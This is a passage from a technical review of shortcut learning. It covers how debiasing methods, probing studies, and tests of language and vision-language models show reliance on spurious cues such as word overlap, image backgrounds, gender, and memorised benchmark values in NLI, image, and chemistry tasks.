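The three corrected models score very differently on non-entailed pairs, the results people usually quote, but nearly the same overall. Much of the gain on non-entailed pairs comes with losses on entailed ones. A model could produce part of this pattern just by answering "entailment" less often, without handling the grammar any better. Comparing the models by ROC AUC, which measures how well each ranks entailed pairs above non-entailed ones, would show how much they really improved.

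Even so, the direction of the change supports the causal claim. These methods added no sentences to MNLI, and the overlap measures contain no information about grammar. Removing the reward for using overlap was enough to eliminate many of the errors that the heuristic predicts. Training on HANS-like sentences corrects these errors far more completely, presumably because MNLI itself has so few exceptions to the heuristic.

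### The cue remains inside corrected models

A correction might remove the cue from a network's internal representation or change what the network does with it. Mendelson and Belinkov tested this on BERT models trained in several ways, including products of experts. They trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to take the list of numbers that BERT produces for each sentence pair and predict whether all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. Half of the pairs in the probe's data had this property.

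Accuracy alone can mislead, because a probe may reach a high score only after seeing many examples. Mendelson and Belinkov therefore also measured compression. In this measure, a sender transmits the correct answers one batch at a time and uses the probe's current predictions to shorten the message. Compression is the message's length without any predictions divided by its length with them. A value of 1 means the predictions don't shorten the message, and higher values mean the probe extracts the property more easily.

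The debiased models in the table used a small BERT as the bias-only model and a version of Clark and colleagues' reweighting method, which multiplies each example's loss by (1 − b(y))^γ, where b(y) is the probability the bias-only model assigns to the correct label. A larger γ gives even less weight to examples that the cue explains.

| BERT model | Compression for overlap | Probe accuracy | HANS, not entailed (lexical overlap) |
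|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | 60% | – |
| Pretrained, not trained on MNLI | 1.9 | 77% | – |
| Standard training on MNLI | 3.2 | 89% | 39% |
| Debiased, small model trained first | 4.8 | 94% | 75% |
| Debiased, both models trained together | 4.9 | 93% | 74% |

Standard training made word overlap easier to extract from the model's representation, and every debiasing method Mendelson and Belinkov tried on MNLI made it easier still. They conclude that the more strongly training pushes a model away from a bias, the more information about that bias its representation contains.

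Their evidence for this as a general rule is weaker. Across seven combinations of dataset and cue, the correlations between compression and improvement on harder test data ranged from −0.26 to 0.76, and only one was negative. But each correlation is based on six to eight models, and none is statistically significant on its own at the usual threshold. On SNLI, two debiased models had lower compression for overlap than the standard model and still did better on HANS. Their experiment increasing γ from 1 to 4 is more persuasive, because it changed only the strength of one method, and compression rose with it.

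This result makes sense because a model has to recognise pairs with many shared words to treat them more cautiously. The probe measures what the representation contains, while the HANS scores measure how the model uses it. A correction can therefore confirm that use of the cue caused the errors without removing the cue. However, further training on data with the same correlation could quickly bring the shortcut back, since the cue is now even easier to extract.

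### Corrections that don't start from a known cue

Most of these methods require someone to know the cue. Group DRO needs a group label for every training and validation example, and DFR needs labels for at least a small balanced set. Clark and colleagues had to choose the measures of overlap by hand. They also tuned the strength of one variant on the test data because they had no separate data with a similar change in the correlation, which they acknowledge is an important caveat.

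Some methods infer the groups from a model's mistakes. Sanh and colleagues use a small BERT for this. Another method, Just Train Twice, trains a network, finds the training examples it gets wrong, and gives these more weight in a second round of training. Such methods require the model to make enough mistakes. Ravuru and Srivastava could not use Just Train Twice on CivilComments because BERT got only about 3% of the training examples wrong.

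Their own program, UNMASK, released in August 2026, tries to find the cues automatically. A language model, GPT-4o, reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any input. The program keeps the patterns that correlate with a label in two separate parts of the data. To test whether the trained classifier uses a pattern, GPT-4o edits it out of some examples, a second language model checks that the meaning hasn't changed, and the program measures how far the classifier's prediction shifts. In a manual check of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct label.

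On MNLI, UNMASK selected ten patterns, including three kinds of word overlap and negation in the hypothesis. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa six. The one BERT didn't use was a pair of words such as "always" in the premise and "never" in the hypothesis. RoBERTa didn't use it either, although it multiplies the odds of contradiction by ten.

Each pattern is a piece of code, so the program can run it on the training data to create group labels for any of the corrections above. A product of experts with additional weights for these groups raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by 12.6 points to 65.0%, and RoBERTa's by 4.1 points to 78.6%. With DFR on CivilComments, BERT's worst-group accuracy was 71.8% using the automatic groups, compared with a published 70.1% using groups labelled by hand. It was 68.2% using patterns that were found by simple word statistics and passed the same statistical checks.

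No correction was best on both tasks. DFR did best on CivilComments but failed on MNLI, and the product of experts with group weights did the reverse. The best way to find patterns also varied. With a product of experts on CivilComments, simple word statistics scored 69.3% and UNMASK scored 66.0%.

UNMASK can't identify spurious patterns entirely on its own. When Ravuru and Srivastava applied it to film reviews, the statistical stage selected words that express the reviewer's opinion, which are part of what the task measures. The editing stage showed that the classifier didn't depend on any of the patterns it could test, so the program discarded them. This was the intended result, but only because the edits preserved the opinion and the classifier could still recognise it. The program also can't find cues that are hard to express as a simple rule about the text, such as a particular writer's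 style.

### When there are almost no exceptions

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender compared five corrections under much harder conditions. One of their datasets had only 1,000 CelebA photographs, 800 for training and 200 for validation. Photographs of blond men made up 1% of each set, which left eight for training and two for validation. Validation accuracy on this group could therefore only be 0%, 50% or 100%. All the corrections started from the same network, which had already undergone standard training.

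Three of the methods were new to this kind of comparison. P-ClArC estimates the direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to gender, and removes it by projecting every example onto a plane perpendicular to that direction. RR-ClArC continues training with an extra penalty,

λ × (∇f · v)²

where v is the gender direction and ∇f is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its internal activity. The product measures how much the output would change if the activity moved slightly in the gender direction. CFKD edits photographs until the network changes its answer and asks a teacher whether the hair colour really changed. If it didn't, the edited photograph joins the training data with its original label.

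| Method | Worst group | Average of the four groups |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 40.6% | 76.2% |
| DFR | 41.8% | 76.9% |
| Group DRO | 43.0% | 77.2% |
| P-ClArC | 55.8% | 77.1% |
| RR-ClArC | 66.1% | 78.6% |
| CFKD | 67.9% | 87.2% |

If the 165 blond men in the test set are the worst group, each worst-group figure has a standard error of almost four points. DFR and group DRO therefore had no clear effect. Eight photographs show too little of how blond men can look, and reweighting them can't add variety. DFR was also at a disadvantage because Delzer and Bender had no spare data, so they retrained the last layer on photographs the network had already memorised. On a medical dataset with 93 training images in the smallest group, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 48.1% to 70.8%, the best result of all the methods.

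RR-ClArC provides the most direct evidence about cause here, since it used the same photographs and penalised sensitivity to gender specifically. Worst-group accuracy rose by more than 25 points, while the average over the groups rose by only 2.4. If blond men were the worst group at the start, the other three groups together must have lost at least 16 points. In that case, relying on gender had lowered accuracy for blond men and raised it for at least some of the others, as expected from a cue that is usually right.

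CFKD's lead is harder to interpret. Its teacher was a second network that Delzer and Bender had trained on a version of the data with equal groups, which gave CFKD information that the other methods lacked. A human teacher could supply the same kind of information, but would have to judge thousands of edited photographs. Bender is also one of CFKD's developers, so an independent comparison would be useful.

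Delzer and Bender also tried to do without gender labels. They clustered heatmaps of what the network relied on, hoping to separate photographs judged by hair from those judged by gender. For the blond-hair task, the heatmaps didn't separate clearly enough to give usable groups.

### Corrections for molecules

In chemistry, attempts to make models ignore scaffolds have been much less successful. The usual approach is to treat each scaffold as a separate environment and look for features that are equally reliable in all of them. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) does this by changing the training objective, while methods such as CORAL push a network to represent molecules from different scaffolds in similar ways. WILDS, a 2021 collection of benchmarks for shifts between training and test data, includes a molecular dataset split by scaffold. Standard training did better on its new scaffolds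 than group DRO, IRM or CORAL. Similar results occur outside chemistry. Delzer and Bender note that independent comparisons of corrections have often given mixed results, and that standard training sometimes matches or beats the specialised methods.

One obstacle is the number of groups. CelebA's blond-hair task has four, but a molecular dataset can have thousands of scaffolds, many of which occur only once or twice. If a scaffold's only molecule is active, there are no exceptions for a method to upweight. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove an upper bound on group DRO's error after T training steps. The bound grows at least in proportion to the number of groups and shrinks as 1/√T, so going from four groups to 1,000 would require at least 62,500 times as many steps to keep the same guarantee. The guarantee is probably pessimistic, but it suggests that methods designed for a handful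 of groups won't carry over easily to molecular data.

Second, a model that ignores the rings discards part of the core feature. Merging scaffolds into a few broad families would reduce the first problem but not this one.

Molecular models may therefore still use scaffold shortcuts, even though these corrections failed. The different ways of splitting the data suggested that models do worse on new scaffolds mainly because they have seen too few similar molecules. The failure of the corrections fits that explanation, because reweighting the training data can't add new molecules.

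## Large pretrained models and use outside the benchmark

Most of the models discussed so far learned their task from the biased dataset itself. Many people now skip that step and use a model already trained on a huge, mixed collection of text or images, which researchers call zero-shot use. Such a model is less likely to pick up the group sizes of CelebA or the habits of MNLI's writers. But it can pick up correlations in its own training data, which may also include the benchmark and its answers.

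### Hair colour without CelebA's labels

*SpurLens* reports a test in which Qwen2-VL, a 2024 model that takes images and text, answered "Does the person in the image have blond hair?" for CelebA photographs. The table shows how often its answers matched the labels.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Blond | 96.6% | 98.3% |
| Not blond | 81.7% | 74.8% |

Qwen2-VL does not fail on blond men as the ResNet-50 of Sagawa and colleagues did, which got 41.1% of them right. But it often answers "blond" for people labelled "not blond". With the group sizes of CelebA's training set, its average accuracy would be about 81%, below the 85% from always answering "not blond". About nine in ten of the men it called blond would have the label "not blond".

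The bell-curve model of CelebA helps to distinguish a loose threshold from a gender bias. Under that model, these accuracies imply that the average scores of blond and non-blond people are 2.7 standard deviations apart for men and 2.8 for women, so Qwen2-VL recognises blond hair about equally well in both. Its threshold for answering "blond" is 0.23 standard deviations lower for women, whereas the classifier with the fewest errors on CelebA would lower it by about 1.1. Any remaining use of gender is therefore about a fifth as strong as CelebA's statistics would justify. It may be weaker still, since women labelled "not blond" may have light brown hair more often than men with that label.

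A model can avoid the bias in this way because it never had to fit CelebA's labels. A classifier trained on those labels learns to require stronger evidence of blond hair before it labels a man blond. Qwen2-VL learned what "blond" means from many other pictures and texts, which need not share CelebA's proportions. However, it also never learned where the labelling company drew the line between blond and light brown. CelebA has been public for over a decade and may well be in Qwen2-VL's training data, but the model probably didn't memorise the labels, since it disagrees with a quarter of those for women who aren't blond.

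CLIP and similar models, which classify a picture by choosing the closest match from one caption per class, get broadly similar results. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on CelebA. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 69.7% to 79.7%, and average accuracy was between 81% and 84%. For Qwen2-VL, the worst group was women who aren't blond, rather than blond men.

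### Birds and backgrounds again

The gaps are much larger on Waterbirds. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues found that the largest CLIP model they tested had an average accuracy of 83.7% but only 31.9% on its worst group, compared with 60.0% for a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. Mentioning the background in the captions lowered CLIP's worst-group accuracy to 10.4%.

*SpurLens* reports the accuracy of the three models in the next table for each combination of bird and background. The models received a definition of "waterbird" that listed the species, so they didn't have to infer which birds the term includes.

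| | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land | Landbird on water | Landbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 95% | 81% | 64% | 96% |
| Llama | 94% | 80% | 39% | 71% |
| LLaVA | 59% | 13% | 77% | 100% |

All three models did worse when the background didn't match the bird. *SpurLens* cautions that these artificial pictures may confuse the models for other reasons. However, every bird in Waterbirds is pasted onto its background, even when the two match, so the artificial look can't easily explain why the models did worse on mismatched pictures.

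Broad training probably helps less here because the correlation also exists outside the dataset. Gulls and ducks appear near water in all kinds of photographs, so a larger collection has the same correlation.

The information needed to do better is already in CLIP. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues kept the model fixed and adjusted only the scores. They collected a few reference pictures for each group, such as waterbirds on land, and replaced the similarity s between a picture and a group's caption with

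s / (D + ε)^λ

Here D is large if the picture lies in a sparse region relative to that group's reference pictures, λ sets the strength of the correction, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A landbird on water may match the caption for a waterbird, but it should lie further from the reference pictures of waterbirds. The correction raised worst-group accuracy from 31.9% to 83.3% on Waterbirds and from 73.4% to 84.9% on CelebA. As with retraining the last layer, this suggests that CLIP represents the bird well enough and that the final comparison gives the background too much weight. The method needs group labels for its reference pictures (56 per group on Waterbirds), so it is less convenient than ordinary zero-shot use.

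### Everyday objects and scenes

Benchmarks built around one known cue give little information about models that answer questions on any subject. The *SpurLens* program therefore searches for cues automatically. For each kind of object, GPT-4 proposes things that often appear beside it, and an object detector ranks photographs by how clearly each proposed cue is present. The program then compares a model's answers on the highest- and lowest-ranked photographs for each cue and keeps the cue that makes the largest difference.

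Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, recognised 96.9% of the objects in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, when the cue was present and 86.4% when it was absent. When the object was missing, the model wrongly reported it in 6.8% of photographs with the cue and 0.3% of those without. GPT-4o-mini also recognised more objects with the cue (88.0%) than without it (67.6%).

Choosing the largest of many differences exaggerates the typical effect. The recognition results may also reflect differences in the objects themselves, since a fire hydrant in a warehouse may be smaller or partly hidden. False reports of an absent object are better evidence because there is no object whose size or position could affect the result. Newer models are not consistently better. Qwen3.5 had a smaller recognition gap than Qwen2-VL on COCO (10.5 points against 15.2) but about twice the gap on a set of ImageNet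 photographs (13.8 against 6.7). This comparison is rough because the program may choose a different cue for each model.

Warning a model about the strongest cue did not remove the gap. Simple classifiers trained on the image encoder's output, before any language model is involved, showed a gap similar in size to Qwen2-VL's. At least some of the reliance on context therefore comes from how these models represent images.

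### SpuriVerse

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, looked for spurious cues behind GPT-4o's errors on 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures. GPT-4o itself attributed 1,717 of these errors to a spurious cue, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases. In one example, the model answered that it was raining because the picture showed an umbrella, although the sun was clearly out.

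To test each explanation, the researchers generated ten pictures with the cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. They kept a case if any of three models was right at least 30 percentage points more often without the cue. This left 124 types of spurious correlation, each with the original picture and ten generated ones that contain the cue.

A difference of three pictures out of ten can arise by chance. If a model were right half the time regardless of the cue, it would pass about 13% of the time, and at least one of three independent models would pass about 35% of the time. But 64% of the cases passed, so chance can't explain most of them.

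| Accuracy | Original pictures | Generated, with cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.3% | 47.2% | 82.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.7% | 41.2% | 76.7% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 31.9% | 50.3% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.0% | 41.6% | 77.9% |
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

All 15 models in the study did worse than guessing on the original pictures. GPT-4o's low score was expected, because Yang and colleagues chose pictures it had got wrong. The other models' scores are more informative, since they show that different models tend to make the same mistakes. Because the pictures were selected for GPT-4o's errors, the results can't be used to estimate how often such errors occur in ordinary use. The 124 cases make up about 0.2% of the questions GPT-4o answered.

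Asking GPT-4o to identify possible spurious features before answering raised its accuracy on the original pictures from 16% to 42%, while asking it to reason step by step raised it only to 25%. Fine-tuning on generated pictures had a larger effect. On a fifth of the correlations, held out from training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 35.2% before fine-tuning, 45.6% after fine-tuning on original pictures of the other correlations, and 78.4% after fine-tuning on generated pictures of those other correlations.

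Yang and colleagues suggest that the model learned a general skill of ignoring distracting cues. But its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by about 14 points, which fits another explanation, that the model learned to avoid the obvious answer. Doing so could improve its accuracy on the fine-tuning data, where the answer that the picture most strongly suggests is usually wrong. After training on HANS-like sentences, BERT similarly began to reject correct restatements. Mixing ordinary questions into the fine-tuning data would help show which explanation is right.

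### Prompted models on HANS

Models fine-tuned on MNLI still fail on many of HANS's non-entailed pairs, but prompted models do better. Min and colleagues asked GPT-4o to label sentence pairs without giving it any examples, and it scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MNLI. They also cite a score of 75% on HANS for GPT-3.5.

GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS. Half of the pairs are entailed, so it must have got at least 64% of the non-entailed pairs right. The BERT models trained on MNLI averaged 7% on those pairs. HANS has been public since 2019, and GPT-4o may have been trained on it. But all the pairs come from thirty templates, so a model that had memorised them would probably score close to 100%.

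A model can score higher on HANS without getting better at inference. When Min and colleagues added a graph of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 87% on HANS but fell to 75% on MNLI. The graphs made GPT-4o more likely to answer "not entailed", much as they had with BERT.

Some evidence also suggests that shared words still help prompted models. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* tested models on sentence pairs in which one sentence contains a metaphor, then had another language model rewrite the metaphorical sentences literally. The average accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B fell from 92% to 86% on the literal versions, which should have been easier if metaphor were the main difficulty.

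The drop was about seven points on two datasets whose paired sentences originally differed in little more than the metaphor, and two points on a dataset of more natural sentences. Rewriting removes shared words, so this pattern is consistent with a reliance on word overlap. However, a third dataset with similarly close pairs showed a drop of only one point. Some rewritten sentences may also have changed meaning while keeping their old label.

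*LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) concludes that prompted models remain far from human performance on general inference. It relies partly on an F1 score of about 52 for Llama-2, a 2023 model, and that result is a poor guide to current models.

### Sentences without nouns

A more recent test compares memory with shortcuts directly. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted all the nouns from sentence pairs and asked eight language models to label what was left. People find many such pairs impossible to judge. To compare models with different starting points, they calculated the share of above-chance accuracy that remained:

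R = 100 × (accuracy after deletion − chance) / (accuracy before − chance)

For example, RoBERTa fine-tuned on MNLI scored 87.8% on intact pairs. Chance is 33.3%, so its R of 72 means it still scored about 73% with all nouns removed. The table compares MNLI with ANLI. *Adversarial NLI* introduced ANLI, a dataset of examples that people wrote to try to fool existing models.

| R without nouns | MNLI | ANLI |
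|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 72 | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 43 | 38 |

A model could do this well on MNLI because it memorized the pairs during training, or because cues such as "not" and "never" remain after the deletion. To distinguish between these explanations, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used new pairs based on Wikipedia text from after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote some hypotheses in MNLI's style and others under instructions to avoid its best-known cues. Volunteers checked the labels. These pairs can't have been in the tested models' training data, so memorization can't raise their scores. The table gives the range across the tested models.

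| | MNLI style | Without cues |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on intact pairs | 98–100% | 93–98% |
| R without nouns | 50–75 | 37–57 |
| R with only nouns and verbs | 42–59 | 62–74 |

Every model kept more of its accuracy on the MNLI-style pairs than on the pairs without cues when the nouns were removed. When only nouns and verbs were left, which also removed words such as "no" and "never", every model tested kept more of its accuracy on the pairs without cues. The hypotheses without cues are also longer, but it is hard to see how length could produce both results. This is strong evidence that current models, including the reasoning model, can use the cues that MNLI's writers left behind.

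The first row suggests that the models don't depend much on the cues when the sentences are intact, since avoiding the cues lowered accuracy by only one to five points. Srikanth and Rudinger drew the same distinction for models that see only the hypothesis. However, these pairs were easy and most had a label from only one volunteer, so harder pairs might show a larger effect.

The results on MNLI itself are less consistent. When nouns were removed, three of the open models lost less accuracy on pairs that a simple classifier could label from the hypothesis alone than on other pairs. GPT-4o lost more on those pairs, and Grok 4.7 showed no clear difference. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis suggest that the hosted models may use other cues on MNLI, such as word overlap, or may have memorized the dataset.

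### When the hypothesis is already known to be true

If a hypothesis states a familiar fact, a model with broad knowledge can accept it without checking whether the premise supports it. BERT mostly lacked this cue. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found signs of this shortcut in BioASQ, a set of biomedical yes-or-no questions that come with passages of evidence.

Without any evidence, the models kept 64–89% of their above-chance ROC AUC. On MNLI, they kept only 26–51% when given only the hypothesis. The wording of the questions doesn't explain the difference, because a simple classifier trained on the questions did no better than always giving the most common answer. Removing everything except nouns and verbs from the evidence had little effect, as expected if the models had already learned the answers.

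Whether answering from memory is a shortcut depends on the task. It can help someone who wants to know whether a drug works, but not someone who wants to know whether a particular paper supports that claim, because the model will miss a paper that reports the opposite. BioASQ can't show how often that would happen, because its evidence usually agrees with the established facts. Editing the passages to support the opposite answer would test it directly.

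### Molecular weight and hidden property names

In chemistry, too, a language model's prior knowledge of a property can look like learning from examples. *Evaluating In-Context Learning in Large Language Models for Molecular Property Regression* (January 2026) tested seven language models on 56 versions of prediction tasks. The models received example molecules with their values in the prompt and had to predict the value for a new one. They predicted molecular weight almost perfectly but did much worse when the researchers applied a nonlinear transformation to the target. Conventional machine-learning models were less affected and overtook them.

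The study attributes the success on raw weight to shortcuts. This is debatable, because counting atoms is how chemists calculate molecular weight. Aspirin has 9 carbon, 8 hydrogen and 4 oxygen atoms, so its weight is 9 × 12.011 + 8 × 1.008 + 4 × 15.999, or 180.16. A cruder rule, such as counting the characters in the SMILES text, would be a shortcut, but near-perfect accuracy seems to require something closer to the real sum. The models' failure after the transformation is clearer evidence that they were not good at working out an unfamiliar function from examples.

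Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs*, separated these abilities by hiding information in stages. They first withheld the property's name, then also replaced the characters in the SMILES text with a consistent code. At each stage they also tested reversed and rescaled values. With 1,000 examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro's predictions of lipophilicity had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured values when everything was visible and 0.35 when everything was hidden. For solubility, the correlation fell only from 0.96 to 0.92, so the model predicted almost as well from the examples alone.

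A linear model based on character counts from the SMILES text did about as well as the fully blinded language models, or better. Without their chemical knowledge, the language models therefore had no clear advantage over this crude description of the molecule.

Prior knowledge could also make predictions worse. On QM7, a dataset of molecular energies, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a correlation of 0.06 with everything visible and 0.44 with everything hidden. Busch and colleagues suspect that hiding the property suppressed false associations. But rescaling also turned awkward values around −1,000 into numbers between 0 and 100, which may explain part of the gain.

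### Recalled measurements

The good results on solubility may reflect memorization, since ESOL and the other MoleculeNet datasets have been on the web for years. A model that estimates a value will often get the first digit right but later digits only by chance. Busch and colleagues therefore measured how many of the predictions that matched the first two significant digits also matched the third. Guessing gives about 10%. For nine versions of GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, the figure was 12% on ESOL, compared with 98% for atomic weights, which the models have clearly memorized.

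Newer models gave a different result. In *Molecular Déjà Vu* (2026), the same group tested 22 models on 12 benchmarks and found that more than half of the models recalled published values on five of the benchmarks. In *Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?*, Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026) found signs of recall on ESOL in six of seven models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reproduced 37% of the published values to three digits.

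Recall also changes how much examples improve accuracy. On ESOL, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a typical error of 0.30 log units with 30 examples and 0.29 with 976. The error of TabPFN, a conventional prediction model pretrained on artificial tables, fell from 0.97 to 0.51. The language model had little to learn from the examples, and its lower error is almost no evidence of how well it would predict the solubility of a new compound.

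Busch and colleagues found no significant recall of test values on three other datasets. On these, the language models did improve with more examples, and with 30 examples Claude Sonnet 5.5 beat every conventional model. On lipophilicity its error was 0.60, against 1.17 for TabPFN, though the advantage shrank as the number of examples grew. Memorised test values therefore can't explain all of the language models' performance. Pretraining seems to have given them some general information about lipophilicity that a conventional model has to learn from data.

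### Newly measured compounds and new scaffolds

A blind challenge protects better against recall, because entrants submit predictions before the organisers release the measurements. One of the three datasets comes from a blind challenge that ASAP Discovery, Polaris and OpenADMET ran in 2025. The dataset records how strongly 1,006 compounds inhibit the main protease of SARS-CoV-2, an enzyme the virus needs to reproduce.

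The language models did not take part in these experiments, but the earlier blinding study came close to a blind test because the data appeared after its nine models' knowledge cutoffs. When the models were given no examples, their predictions had a median correlation of 0.37 with the measured values. The predictions were informative, but a correlation of that size doesn't require much understanding of the enzyme. For instance, larger molecules often bind more strongly, so a rough estimate of size might account for part of the correlation.

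The later study used newer models more than a year after the challenge, so the answers could already have been in their training data. Busch and colleagues checked for this by searching seven public text collections and applying the digit test, and found no sign of recall. They chose the test molecules at random, so close relatives of a test molecule could appear among the examples. The results show that the models can predict new measurements within a familiar project, but not whether they can make predictions for molecules with a new scaffold.

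In *Classical structural priors improve neural molecular representations in molecule language models*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested three models that learn from chemical structures paired with written descriptions. They kept the models fixed and trained a small network on their output for eight MoleculeNet tasks, using scaffold splits. The average ROC AUC was between 0.68 and 0.72. When they repeated the experiment with models trained to give similar internal representations to molecules with similar fingerprints, the averages rose to between 0.71 and 0.73.

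These scores are modest. The best of the three original models scored 0.73 on BBBP and 0.74 on BACE, while Chemprop reached 0.90 and 0.86 on Reimer and colleagues' scaffold splits. The comparison is rough, because the splits may differ and Chemprop could adapt all its weights to the task. The scores give no sign that training on text has solved the problem of generalizing to new scaffolds. They also don't show that the models rely on scaffolds, because Lee and colleagues report no random splits for comparison and a scaffold split often puts closely related molecules in both the training and test sets.

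About half of the largest improvement came from a single dataset, MUV, where the original model scored 0.54, barely better than guessing. Training on fingerprint similarity could also make activity cliffs harder to predict, since it moves the representations of nearly identical molecules closer together even when their activity differs.

### What unknown training data leave open

Researchers can count the blond men in CelebA's training photographs, change how heavily those photographs are weighted, retrain a classifier and see whether its errors go away. They can't do any of this with GPT-4o. They can still edit an input to show that the model responds to a cue, but they can't establish where that response came from. For example, a multimodal model's errors on Waterbirds might come from photographs of gulls at sea, from captions that mention the water but not the bird, or from a later stage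 of training.

Good results are just as hard to explain. Qwen2-VL's accuracy on blond men may come from more varied training pictures, or its developers may have deliberately corrected for this well-known failure. More varied pictures would probably also make the model less reliant on cues that nobody has publicised, whereas a targeted correction might not.

Searching public training data can only partly show whether a model has seen a benchmark. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched for benchmark text in the training data of OLMo 2, an earlier version of two of the models they tested. Whether a premise appeared in that data made no consistent difference to how well a model coped with missing words. Of 80 comparisons, 7 showed statistically significant differences, in both directions, when about 4 would be expected by chance. But such a search finds only exact copies, so it would miss a benchmark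 that had been reworded or reformatted.

A model can't have memorized newly written test items, but it may still have learned the dataset's style. MNLI's training pairs have been public since 2017, and a language model trained on them could have learned that "never" suggests a contradiction without seeing any test pairs. It could also have learned this from ordinary text, in which people often use negation to disagree. OLMo's training data is public, so researchers could remove every copy of MNLI they can find, train the model again and test it on the new pairs. If the cues still helped, MNLI would not be their only source.
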